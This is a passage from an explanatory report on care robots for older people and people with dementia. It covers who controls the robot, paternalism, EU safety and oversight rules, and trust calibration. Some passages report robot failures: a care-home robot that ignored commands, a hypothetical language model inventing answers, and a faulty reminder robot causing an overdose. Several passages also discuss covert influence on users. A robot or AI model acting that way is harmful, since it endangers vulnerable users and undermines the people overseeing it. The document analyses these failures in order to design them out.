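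For *Heteromated Decision-Making* (2023), Paluch, Aal and colleagues held two workshops with ten experts from Austria, Germany and Japan, in fields including law, nursing and philosophy. One expert, who works with robots that lead group exercises alongside a care worker, said a robot that makes its own decisions might be a problem there because the care worker is supposed to have control. A German expert argued that complete safety is impossible, so robots need some freedom to act. Paluch and colleagues ask whether people who knowingly accept the risk of a robot should be allowed to have one.

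The workshops left open who would be liable if the robot injured somebody. A manufacturer or care home that might have to pay has a reason to want the final say over what the robot does. One participant objected to the exercise itself, arguing that the people who will live with a robot should negotiate what it is for. The criticism is fair, since the workshops were for experts.

### A mother who does not want the robot

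*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) describes an invented case harder than Louis's. María has had a stroke and now has difficulties with memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she does not want it.

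If her present wishes decide the matter, Matthew has to accept her refusal. She is the one who would live with the robot, and disabled people have long had others assume that they don't know their own needs. However, she may be refusing because she has forgotten her last fall.

If protecting her is the deciding factor, Matthew installs the robot, because an alert could save her life after a second stroke. But fear of an accident can justify almost any restriction. Matthew would also worry less with the robot in place, so he is a poor judge of whether it is there for her sake.

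A third position, relational autonomy, starts from the idea that people form their values and make their choices with the support of others, so a decision they need help with can still be their own. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, gives relatives and friends of a person with dementia three duties: to help work out what she wants, to base decisions on her values instead of their own interests, and to be able to justify what they decide. On this view, Matthew would begin by asking why María refuses. If she hates the thought of a camera, she might accept a call button or a daily phone call.

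The positions conflict most when a person's present wishes contradict her earlier values. Suppose María was cautious all her life and now sends the robot away. Her son could appeal to her earlier caution to overrule what she wants now. Kropf's duty to justify decisions gives her some protection, but only if someone outside the family asks for the justification. Kropf also limits his argument about robots to early dementia, when people can still mostly communicate and interact.

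Ghosh and colleagues define robot-mediated paternalism as a robot's involvement in an action that is meant to benefit the user, when she does not know its objective or does not want it. María could accept the robot freely and still be treated paternalistically each time it alerted Matthew without her consent. The definition also covers covert influence, such as steering her towards healthier meals without telling her that this is the robot's purpose. Paternalism is ableist when a person's disability is the only justification for it.

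Age can have the same effect. A post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog describes a digital assistant that tells someone to put the wine back in the fridge and go to bed, and warns that it will otherwise notify their family and physician. The post then raises the question of what readers would think if the drinker were eighty.

One reply to the charge is that it does not fit every case of overriding. Louis's relatives partly want to spare themselves work and debt, and interference for the carers' benefit is not paternalism. It needs a different defence, based on what is fair between him and them. A more direct reply is Jenkins and Draper's argument that a restriction now may protect more freedom later. Ghosh and colleagues themselves accept that good care can involve overriding a decision, for example when a person with dementia is in danger. They add that dementia is a small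 part of disability, and that care should still promote as much autonomy as possible. Their framework is unfinished and has no data behind it, but designers can use its definition to ask whether the user knows what a function is for and wants it.

### What people with dementia object to

Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia, most of them at an early stage, and 15 family carers in Germany. They used comic strips to present a GPS bracelet, a camera system that detects bad moods and alerts carers, and a dressing aid. Most of the people with dementia had never used the devices. None of these was a robot, but robots can do similar things, such as reporting where someone is or prompting them through a task.

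The interviewees generally liked the bracelet because it could let people go out alone. Some carers would give up the wearer's privacy to make her safer, whereas some people with dementia would accept less safety to keep their privacy. Others with dementia did not want to go out alone even with a bracelet because they feared accidents. One man predicted that if someone kept going to a lake after being told not to, the bracelet would reveal it and the person would be reproached. Relatives can use such reports in ways that hurt the user, even if the data never leave the family.

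Many interviewees firmly rejected permanent tracking. Löbe and Petersen had also described a bracelet that sends a signal only when the wearer leaves a set area. The fall alarm in the example household works similarly, calling the daughter only if the woman does not answer.

People with dementia and carers liked the mood camera least, because they believed in the right to be angry or sad. Some found it acceptable for the dressing aid to suggest the order for putting clothes on, but many thought it patronising for a machine to choose the clothes. One carer expected a man with dementia to take a suggestion more readily from a clothes hanger than from the person looking after him, since depending on people for such things soon feels patronising.

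Users and carers may also want different things from the same robot. Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, reviewed 16 studies, some with only three participants. In one study of a telepresence robot, which lets people call and look around from elsewhere, older people with dementia prioritised medicine reminders, dispensing and emergency calls, while carers and health professionals valued remote monitoring. If a family carer buys the robot, the company has reason to design for the carer's priorities.

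### Programming a robot with a failing memory

Relatives often take over the settings because they assume that someone with memory problems could not manage them. In *PODER*, Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues asked seven people aged 62 to 91 to program a small robot with an animated face. Six had mild cognitive impairment, and one had just been diagnosed with dementia. None had programmed a robot before.

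Each participant worked with a researcher for one and a half to two and a half hours to decide how the robot should react when the participant did well in a memory game, when a week of training brought no improvement, and after a stressful day. Participants wrote the robot's lines on large paper cards, drew its facial expressions, and could turn its head by hand to show a movement. They then assembled the program from blocks on a screen with the researcher's help, watched the robot perform it, and changed what they disliked.

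The programs reflected personal tastes that a carer might not have guessed. A fan of the film *Top Gun* had the robot show a jet and fireworks and play the film's music. Another man wanted a celebration when he was frustrated, and asked the researchers if they expected him to cry. One woman thought the robot's voice made "Good job" sound condescending. Participants rated usability at 68 out of 100 on average, a typical score for such scales, but all said the system was easy to work with.

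The participants were volunteers working with an expert in a single session. They programmed encouragement and relaxation, not rules about medicine or data, and the study did not test whether they could change a program by themselves a month later. It does show that people with memory problems can make decisions about a robot when they can see the result at once and someone helps them with the screen. A daughter could give that help, as long as she leaves the choices to her mother.

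Participants also wanted the robot to hold conversations, give advice and encourage them. Cruz-Sandoval, Riek and colleagues worry that these features might influence users' decisions or deceive them. But they concede that it may be paternalistic for researchers to refuse what people with cognitive impairment ask for.

### A couple in New Hampshire

Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They could not find enough home care, so she wrote to a robotics professor, whose laboratory at the University of New Hampshire now runs a Stretch 4 robot in their flat. According to the Los Angeles Times, it comes out several times a day and asks, for instance, whether Brian wants to exercise now, yes or no. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video.

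Robbie also prompts him about meals, water, medicine and his evening routine. It waits until he is in the bathroom before reminding him to wash. The full protocol hangs on the wall. Brian says he had realised he could not remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda says it saves her hours of work a day, and she can now go out for groceries or a game of mahjong.

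Robbie's question suits a man with memory loss because he does not have to remember agreeing to anything. He can say no each time, although he can choose only among activities already on the list. The poster lets him and his wife check what the robot is supposed to do. They both gain from the arrangement, unlike Louis and his relatives.

Conflicts would begin if he started saying no. Brenda may be at the shops when he turns down lunch, and the newspaper does not describe what Robbie does then or who can edit the protocol. They could agree now that the robot will keep one refused lunch private but message her after two in a row. The couple's own words are good evidence that they value the robot, but this is only one household, and it has the support of a university laboratory.

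### A care home near Barcelona

From April to June 2023, a care home near Barcelona tried out Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and speech recognition. It was meant to give reminders and news, make conversation and liven up the music session for 30 women in the dining hall. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) observed the trial about two days a week for its first seven weeks.

Temi moved by itself only because of other people's work. Two engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the hall, and the tables and chairs then had to stay where they were. The engineers returned only twice. One care worker, on top of her normal duties, typed dialogue for the robot from a distance, dealt with faults and rephrased residents' questions so that it could answer them. When she was busy, little happened. One morning she switched Temi on and left the room to see how it would manage. Within minutes a colleague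 called her on the walkie-talkie to turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around and ignoring commands.

The woman who ran the weekly music session normally held the residents' hands, but she had to stay next to the Temi robot to operate it, so the staff stopped using it in the session. Residents asked the robot things like when they could go home, and it almost never had an answer. Most of the time it ended up switched off at the back of the room.

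The residents were free to ignore Temi, but few seemed to feel entitled to direct it. Most did not want to be interviewed, saying that the robot had nothing to do with them or that they might say something ignorant. One thought it was a curiosity for the engineers. People who feel this way are unlikely to give a robot orders, even if the settings allow it.

The study follows only one robot in one home, but it suggests that the right to instruct or stop a robot is of little use unless somebody has time to exercise it. The care worker's colleague could see that Temi had gone wrong, yet called her back to turn it off. All staff, and any residents who are able to, should know how to turn the robot off.

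### Assigning authority

Jenkins and Draper recommend that everyone negotiate the terms of a robot's use in advance. A family or care home could do this by following the steps below before the robot arrives.

1. Go through the robot's functions separately. A woman who can no longer keep track of her pills may still know perfectly well that she does not want a camera in the bedroom.
2. For each function, write down who may instruct the robot, who may override the user, who may see the data and who may change the settings. Start with the user's name in all four places. Anyone else who wants a place needs a reason that concerns this person and this function. Paying the bill is not enough.
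3. Tie each override to a particular danger, such as a double dose, and say how long it lasts. The robot should tell the user when someone overrides her, and who it was.
4. Decide whom, if anyone, the robot tells when she refuses something. This should depend on what she agreed to earlier and on how much harm the refusal could do.
5. Choose someone to settle disputes who gains nothing from the result, such as a nurse or family doctor.
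6. Name a person close by who can switch the robot off and keep it working, and make sure that this person has time for it.
7. Set a date for review. Bring it forward after a hospital stay, a change of medicine, a new carer, a software update or a run of refusals.

The agreement should fit on one sheet that hangs where the user can see it, as in New Hampshire. She should help write it, with the robot there to demonstrate each rule, as in PODER.

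### The example household as memory worsens

The 79-year-old woman with the leased robot currently makes all the decisions herself. If she develops dementia, the four powers could shift as follows.

| | Now | She forgets some conversations and pills | She can no longer follow an explanation of what the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may instruct | She does. The robot passes on her daughter's suggestions as suggestions. | She does. The robot repeats the reason for each reminder. | She can still ask for things and send the robot away. Her daughter and a nurse set the daily routine. |
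| Who may override her | Nobody. If she does not answer after a fall, the robot calls her daughter, as she has arranged. | Nobody, apart from the limit on second doses that she set earlier. | Her daughter or the nurse, only for medicines and falls. |
| Who sees the data | She does. Her daughter hears only about falls that she does not answer. | She and her daughter go through the pill dispenser's record together once a week. | Her daughter and the nurse see the medicine and fall records. Nobody has a live camera picture, except after a fall. |
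| Who changes settings | She does. | She does, with her daughter's help. The robot asks her to confirm the change the next day. | Her daughter, if the nurse agrees. The robot still announces each change. |
| Review | Every six months | Every three months, with the nurse | Every month, including whether to keep the robot |

The middle column matters most because it covers her last good chance to say what she would want in the right-hand one. Many of the people with dementia whom Löbe and Petersen interviewed refused the devices for now but could imagine using them if their illness progressed. She might say now that her daughter may see the medicine record one day but never the camera. She might later disagree. If she becomes frightened whenever the robot enters the room, her earlier consent is a poor reason to keep sending it in.

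Help with medicines would be the first function to change. A robot in *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) offers people with dementia graded help with their medicines. They control the help, and carers can configure and review it. The evaluation used healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, so it gives little evidence of how the help would work for someone who is confused. In this household, the robot could start with a spoken reminder, then show her which compartment to open, and ring her daughter only if the compartment stayed shut. The robot could keep fetching things as it does now for much longer, since she can still tell when it brings the wrong slippers.

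The woman's daughter should not decide alone when to move to the next column, because each move gives the daughter more power. The robot should not decide by counting missed pills either, since they may only mean that the woman dislikes the side effects. The count can prompt a conversation between the woman and the nurse, who would judge each function separately. The moves should also be reversible. If an infection leaves the woman confused for two weeks, the nurse and her daughter may need to run the medicine routine, and she should get control of it back when the confusion passes.

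## Making the robot safe and letting the user see that it is

A robot with wheels, an arm and a camera can hurt the person it helps, no matter who controls it. Its designers have to reduce that danger before they try to make the user feel safe, because people who feel safe near a dangerous machine take fewer precautions.

### What can go wrong at home

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. Manufacturers must first remove hazards where they can, then add protection against those that remain, and finally inform users about any risk that is left. Suppose the 79-year-old woman with the leased robot wants tea in the living room. A lidded cup removes most of the danger of scalding. A speed limit on the arm near her body protects her if the lid comes off. A warning in the manual about hot drinks comes last because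 it helps only if she remembers it.

The examples in this table are invented.

| Hazard | How it could hurt her | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The robot rolls into her ankles or pins her against a door | Rounded, padded parts, low speed and force, and sensors that also detect a person lying on the floor |
| Falling robot | It tips over while turning with a full laundry basket | A low, heavy base and a limit on how far it can reach with a load |
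| Dropped object | The battery dies and the gripper lets go of a glass | A gripper that stays closed without power |
| Wrong object | It brings her sleeping pills instead of her painkillers | A barcode check, and a question to her before it hands over medicine |
| Missed or repeated alert | The fall alarm fails because the internet is down | A second connection over the mobile network and regular test calls |
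| Outside access | A stranger watches her through the camera or moves the arm | Separate passwords for each person, a camera cover and a log of connections |

The Machinery Regulation already requires some of these remedies. A robot must not drop what it is holding when its power fails, and a lost wireless connection must not create a danger.

Robots with legs are harder to stop safely than robots with wheels. Under the Regulation, a machine's motors must normally lose power once it has stopped. A wheeled robot would then stand still, but a 30-kilogram humanoid could collapse, possibly onto the person who stopped it. The Regulation also requires that an emergency stop create no new danger, and it allows protective movements, so a humanoid would have to sit or kneel before its legs lose power.

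Missed alerts are easier to overlook than collisions. A fall alarm that has lost its connection looks like one that works, and its user may find out only when she is on the floor. Repeated alerts can be dangerous too. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues) describes a faulty robot that keeps reminding a person with dementia to take the same dose until she has taken too much.

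In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, 48 older adults rated the idea that a robot should call for help in an emergency 4.9 out of 5, and no item scored higher. They also wanted a robot to switch itself back on some time after its owner turns it off, so that nobody forgets it, and rated this idea 4.6, compared with 4.2 from professional caregivers. But an arm that starts moving by itself could injure someone, so one solution is to have the fall alarm and reminders come back on a timer while the arm waits for a command.

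### ISO 13482

The main international standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. Salem and colleagues point out that it covers hazards such as a robot's shape, noise, movement and unexpected start-up, but not the danger of people relying on a robot too much or too little.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, no longer covers robots that carry people but adds cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. It has clauses on collisions, instability while carrying a load, mental stress and the robot's own decisions. For most hazards, it follows the Machinery Regulation's order of safe design, protective measures and then information, after which the manufacturer must check the result.

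The draft also sets how reliable each safety function must be according to how severe an injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. This should help people who cannot step out of the way, since the same arm movement is riskier for them. Under the draft, designers should also consider whether borrowed figures, such as how fast people approach a machine, fit older people and children.

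In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the second edition of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* as a final draft awaiting approval. The draft excludes medical devices, so a feeding arm sold as a medical device would have to meet other rules. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally recognised can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements.

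### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Robots lawfully put on the market before that date can stay on sale. Several of the regulation's requirements affect how much control a user has.

A robot that acts with some autonomy must keep to its defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. If a machine has more than one control position, using one must block the others, except for the stop controls. If a remote operator were steering the robot, the woman could not steer against the operator but could always stop the arm.

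Where relevant, the robot must also tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. Under the Regulation, operators are the people who run, adjust, clean or repair a machine. The woman is an operator as long as she gives the orders. If she is bedridden and a carer runs the robot, she may be only an "exposed person", and the robot would then have to explain its actions to the carer but not to her. Manufacturers should have the robot explain its actions to both.

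The Regulation also limits what the user can change. Manufacturers must prevent both the robot and its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a danger. The woman could teach her robot to dust a new shelf, but she could not raise its top speed beyond the safe limit. The robot should tell her when it has reached such a limit, or she may think she made a mistake teaching it.

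Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software from tampering, and the robot must collect evidence of any change to it. Some Norwegians who met the robot EVE wanted a log of every outside connection. The Regulation only partly gives them this, because the logs of interventions and safety decisions are for national authorities, and these rules give users no right to read them.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, because the detailed standards would come too late. European trade unions had opposed an earlier version of the request, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They argued that the dangers of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies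 that had not yet acted would not use the extra time either. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Regulation did not include the delay.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person overseeing the system, who does not have to be the user, must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it.

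The duty was due to apply to machinery from August 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the change as a way to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

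The requirements that the Commission must carry over include human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It need not carry over Article 26, which obliges an organisation that uses high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. A care home could therefore own a robot that staff can stop but that nobody is responsible for watching.

A robot's AI software is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the new definition, a part that only assists the user has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. Software that suggests exercises would probably not be covered by the rules, while a fall detector would count as a safety component.

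The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when a component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. Manufacturers can avoid this by using conventional sensors and limits for safety, which is often the better design. Industry groups complained that nobody had settled what "self-evolving" means. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a model that stops learning before it is sold.

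| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Published in 2014. A second edition was awaiting approval in mid-2026. |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027. |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in machinery | The Commission must add it to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in medical devices | The AI Act applies directly from 2 August 2028. |
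| Human oversight of AI that recognises emotions | The AI Act applies directly from 2 December 2027. |

The last row could affect companion robots that try to read the user's mood from her face. For systems that the AI Act covers directly, companies can also keep selling a model that was already on the market at the start date until they change its design significantly. Robots change through software updates, so how long this exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant. None of these laws protects the buyer of a robot sold only in the United States.

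### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A conventional reminder robot follows rules that an engineer can read. Many newer robots replace some such rules with machine learning. A learned control policy is a neural network trained on examples to turn camera images into movements. A language model can turn a vague request, such as "bring me the thing for my eyes", into a plan.

These methods let robots do things they could not do with fixed rules. A language model could have answered the Barcelona residents who asked their robot when they could go home, but it might have made up a date. Regulation 2026/1744 lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks specific to AI.

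Learned behaviour is harder to predict because there is no written rule that an engineer can check. Different lighting, a new tablecloth or a reworded request may change what the robot does, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Figure's success rate for its humanoids is an average over 30 homes, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the robot will work in her kitchen. A robot that interprets free-form speech can also misunderstand its user in more ways than one with a few buttons.

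Some arithmetic shows how much testing a robot would need. Suppose it has a probability p of making a harmful mistake each time it hands something over. The chance that it completes n handovers without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot completes n handovers without harm, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful mistakes is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such handovers, that limit is 0.3%, which at ten handovers a day would still allow a harmful mistake roughly once a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 handovers without harm, in homes like those where people will use the robot. An update that retrains the software could mean starting the tests again.

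Manufacturers cannot run that many trials after each update, so they need a design in which most mistakes do little harm. They can let the learned software propose an action and have simpler software check it against fixed limits on speed, force and location. Engineers can test each limit separately, and the limits stay the same when the learned software changes. This design also fits the Machinery Regulation's requirement that a robot keep to its defined task and space.

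Fixed limits work less well for mistakes about meaning. For example, a force limit won't stop the robot from handing over the wrong pills. For medicines, the robot should check for an exact barcode match and ask the woman to confirm, however high the learned software's confidence score is. If she asks whether she can take two, it should read out the pharmacist's instructions or offer to call the pharmacy rather than compose its own answer. Emergency messages to her daughter should also have fixed wording.

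### What makes a robot feel safe

Akalin, Kristoffersson, Loutfi and a colleague published a taxonomy of the factors that influence perceived safety in 2023. *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) draws on it to list the context of use, comfort, familiarity, predictability and transparency, the sense of control, and trust. Including trust complicates the claim that trust depends on perceived safety, because the influence may run both ways. A study that measures both at the same time cannot show which came first.

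Size, distance and movement also affect how safe a robot seems. In an earlier study that Hashimoto and colleagues cite, people preferred to stay further away from a robot dog when it stood still, because they could not tell what it would do next and worried that it would move suddenly. A robot that waits motionless beside an armchair may therefore be less reassuring than its designer expects. Other studies found that robot dogs seemed safer when they used gestures and visual signals to communicate, and that people reacted better when a human held the robot on a leash, which made it obvious that somebody was in control.

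Hashimoto and colleagues tested posture with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the dominant posture, Spot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised, and in the submissive posture it crawled on bent legs with its arm tucked in. Both conditions had the same top speed, half a metre per second, and the software kept the same distance from obstacles. Each of 21 people walked past the robot 32 times, either in a corridor 1.2 metres wide or at a crossing.

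Participants rated the submissive robot 3.5 out of 5 for safety and the dominant one 3.2. Eleven had a more negative impression of the dominant robot, and some found it intimidating or scary. One felt threatened by the submissive robot because it looked like a dog stalking its prey. Participants also rated the crossing 0.3 points safer than the narrow corridor, so the space affected the ratings as much as the robot's posture did.

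The participants' behaviour hardly changed. They kept about the same distance from both versions, and Hashimoto and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly people and robot got past each other. In the corridor, the human usually walked around the robot. A difference of 0.3 points may be too small to affect what people do, or the corridor may have left them little choice.

People who had met Spot in person gave it lower safety ratings (3.3) than people who knew it only from photos and videos (3.5). The researchers had expected the opposite. Some participants lost confidence when the robot stumbled or behaved inconsistently, while others grew more comfortable after a few rounds. Familiarity probably helps only if the robot behaves well while people are getting used to it. The participants were mostly young, highly educated men, and none needed care. People who use a walking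 frame cannot easily step around a robot, and may feel differently about one that makes them do so.

### A humanoid in elder care

Perceived safety is also associated with more favourable views of a robot as a helper. The older adults who wanted emergency calls took part, with 53 professional caregivers, in a Polish study of 101 people. They met in groups of 12 to 20 for 60 to 90 minutes, watched a presentation of TIAGo, a wheeled humanoid, and then tried it out. Afterwards they rated the robot on five scales and completed a questionnaire about what a care robot should do.

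Participants who felt safer were more in favour of the robot's assistive role, such as reminders and fall detection (r = 0.35). Feeling safer was more strongly linked to support for its social role, such as easing loneliness (r = 0.47). Squaring these correlations suggests that feelings of safety shared roughly 12% of their variation with support for the assistive role and 22% with support for the social role.

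Perceived safety had the highest correlation of the five scales for both roles, but not by much. For the assistive role, likeability and perceived intelligence both reached 0.31, which is 0.04 below perceived safety. With 101 people, a gap that small could easily be chance. Participants who enjoyed the session may also have rated everything higher.

The safety scale has three items, on which people rate how anxious, agitated or surprised they feel. It therefore measured how calm they were in a supervised group, with a robot that showed them news, games and exercises. The study supports the claim that people who are calm around a robot tend to welcome more kinds of help from it, but it cannot show that making the robot seem safer would lead them to welcome more.

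### When the user stops listening

A robot that annoys its user can become less safe even if it never touches her, as Menon explains in *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance published by the University of York. Many care robots follow the principle of reablement, which means helping people do things instead of doing things for them. Such a robot can point out that the oven is on, but the user has to turn it off. If she is annoyed enough to ignore the robot or switch it off, its warnings can't protect anyone.

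Menon traces this disengagement to a loss of social credibility. A robot has social credibility when it follows the manners of the home, and it can lose it by interrupting too often, coming too close or failing to react to what the user tells it. An experiment by Menon and a colleague supports the link between social credibility and safety. Menon also cites drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would help. Warnings are especially easy to dismiss when they contradict what the user believes, for instance that she turned the oven off.

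The guidance recommends setting a disengagement threshold. When the robot's credibility falls below it, the robot should drop, delay or soften less important messages so that the user still listens to urgent ones. For example, it might stop offering drinks so that she still reacts to the oven warning.

Credibility is hard to measure. A woman who does not answer may be fed up, asleep or hard of hearing, and each needs a different remedy. The robot would also be deciding which messages to withhold, and it might withhold one she considers important, such as the offer of a drink if she often forgets to drink. It would be better for her to rank the messages in advance, and for the robot to tell her when it cuts some of them. A mute control lets her silence the robot without having to switch it off.

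Menon also notes that people are more willing to switch off a robot they regard as a mere device than one that seems intelligent and social. Designers who make a robot seem more alive for this reason could reduce its credibility instead of increasing it, because many older people dislike robots made to seem like something they are not.

The Machinery Regulation treats informing the user, which is all an alert does, as the last resort. This suggests a different solution for the oven. An oven that turns itself off after an hour without supervision removes most of the hazard, even if no one is listening. She could still extend the time when cooking a stew. Robots should keep their alerts for dangers that have no such fix.

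### Safe but frightening, unsafe but reassuring

Salem and colleagues point out that a home robot with a safety certificate can still frighten the person who lives with it. That person may leave the room when the robot comes in, ask a daughter to stay while it works, press the stop button when nothing is wrong, or gradually give up asking it for things.

Before trying to calm her, the company should find out whether she has a reason to worry. The people who lost confidence after Spot stumbled had noticed a real problem. If the robot is working properly, the company can change how it behaves without changing its safety limits. The robot can approach from the front, keep its arm low, announce itself before it enters a room and wait further away. She can practise stopping it while it is carrying something harmless, and start with jobs that keep it at a distance. Showing her the certificate is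 unlikely to help much, since she is reacting to how the robot moves.

The opposite mismatch is harder to notice because nobody complains. A soft robot with a friendly voice can make people careless. The woman may stop checking labels, or ask the robot to bring hot soup the day after it dropped a cup. Her daughter may stop testing the fall alarm because it has never failed, even though it has never been needed.

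Salem and colleagues tested how readily people follow a faulty robot's requests. Forty people visited a house near their university, supposedly to have lunch with a friend who was late. The friend's robot asked them to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant pot, and use the friend's laptop with a password it gave them. Some participants had first seen the robot move erratically and carry out the wrong instruction. These participants rated it less trustworthy but followed its requests as readily as the others did.

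In explaining their actions, 26 of the 40 participants said they were simply following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and others may have thought the same without saying so. People might be more careful at home, without researchers nearby. But noticing a fault was not enough to make these participants act on it, so designers should not count on users to catch a robot's mistakes.

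Designers should make the robot's limits visible and rely less on the user's vigilance. If a sensor fails, the robot should refuse to carry hot drinks and explain why. If it cannot read a label, it should say so instead of guessing. Salem and colleagues note that cars need regular safety tests while home robots do not. A leasing company could offer a yearly inspection of the brakes, gripper and sensors. The woman and her daughter could also test the fall alarm on the first Sunday of each month by having the robot call and checking that the daughter's phone rings.

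Correcting one mismatch can cause the other. A lower arm and a gentler voice may help a frightened user relax, but they could make an overconfident one pay even less attention, so the company has to find out which problem a household has. Questionnaires are not enough, because both the people who walked past Spot and those who obeyed the faulty robot gave a robot lower ratings but didn't treat it differently. Whoever visits should also watch what the woman does when the robot comes towards her with a full cup.

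## Earning trust that matches what the robot can do

A robot can be gentle, certified and pleasant and still fail to remind its user to take a pill. How much users rely on a robot depends on what they believe about it, and they start forming those beliefs before it arrives.

Gul and colleagues distinguish performance-based trust, which rests on how capable and reliable the robot is at a task, from relation-based trust, which means accepting the robot as a social partner. Someone might rely completely on a pill dispenser they never speak to, or adore Paro, the robotic seal, without relying on it for anything.

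At first, her trust in the robot rests only on second-hand information, such as films, the company's promises and her daughter's enthusiasm. It then comes to depend mainly on her own experience, and the first days seem to matter most. *A matter of consequences* reports two studies, one in which 154 people responded to an interactive story about a robot and one in which six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Mistakes affected trust more when the robot made them early and when the consequences were severe.

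A few days are too small a sample to judge a robot's reliability, though. Suppose a robot gives two reminders a day and misses 2% of them at random. It has a 25% chance of missing at least one in the first week. A robot that misses 6% has a 42% chance of missing none in that week. One household may therefore stop trusting the better robot while another stops checking the worse one.

### Too little trust and too much

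Too little trust leads to disuse. A woman who puts a good fall alarm in a drawer because it once rang for a dropped book will get no help from it when she falls. But people also refuse robots for reasons that have nothing to do with trust, and better reliability figures would not change their minds. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, quote an older person who had tried a feeding robot and could think of somebody who needed one but might be too proud and stubborn to accept it.

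Too much trust leads people to rely on a robot where it is weak. Cision's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that almost 90% of participants in the faulty-robot experiment followed the robot's odd requests. Maha Salem says in the release that she had expected common sense to prevail.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) found that people's willingness to do what a robot asked depended more on the request than on the robot's record, and that whether they could undo the result made a significant difference. A robot may therefore be more effective at making its user pause if it points out that an action is irreversible than if it gives a general warning about its accuracy.

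Harvard's engineering school describes a field test in which Serena Booth sent a robot to ask passers-by to let it into a locked student residence. People on their own did so in 19% of trials, and groups in 71%. When the robot was inside and asked to be let out, people agreed in 40% of trials. Lone strangers were much more cautious than Salem's volunteers, although only one of the 108 people asked whether the robot had card access. Some may have opened the door out of kindness or curiosity, without trusting the robot. The difference between groups and individuals is still a warning for care homes and families, where everyone may assume somebody else has checked.

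### When the user should check

To match her trust to what the robot can do, the user needs a reliability figure for each task, a record to compare that figure with, and a rule for when to check. The numbers in this example are invented.

A 79-year-old woman leases a robot that, according to the leasing company, delivers 98% of medicine reminders on time. At 60 reminders a month, she should expect about one miss (60 × 0.02 = 1.2). She counts three in the first month, which could be bad luck, since a robot as good as the company says would miss three or more in about 12% of months. In the second month it misses four more. Such a robot would miss seven or more out of 120 only about 1% of the time, so she should now use her own estimate of the miss rate, 7/120 or about 6%, instead of the company's 2%.

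Whether a 6% miss rate matters depends on the medicine. A check is worth making when

m × f × h > c

Here m is the robot's miss rate, f is the share of doses she would forget without a reminder, h is the time she would give up to avoid missing one dose, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose she forgets one dose in four without a reminder, and checking the dispenser takes a minute. She would give up two hours to avoid missing her heart tablet, but only ten minutes to avoid missing a vitamin.

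| | Expected loss per dose at the company's 2% | Expected loss per dose at her own 6% | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | 0.02 × 0.25 × 120 = 0.6 minutes | 0.06 × 0.25 × 120 = 1.8 minutes | Yes, once she knows the real rate |
| Vitamin | 0.02 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.05 minutes | 0.06 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.15 minutes | No |

If she would give up five hours to avoid missing the heart tablet, the loss at 2% would already be 1.5 minutes, and she should have checked from the start. A reliable robot can still need checking when a mistake is serious and checking takes little time.

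She cannot count missed reminders from memory, because it is hard to notice a reminder that never came. The robot's own log may fail along with the reminder. A separate dispenser that records which compartments stayed shut gives a better count, and her daughter or the pharmacist could compare it with the schedule once a month. The count covers only reminders, so it is not evidence of how well the robot tells two bottles apart.

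### The claim as a causal chain

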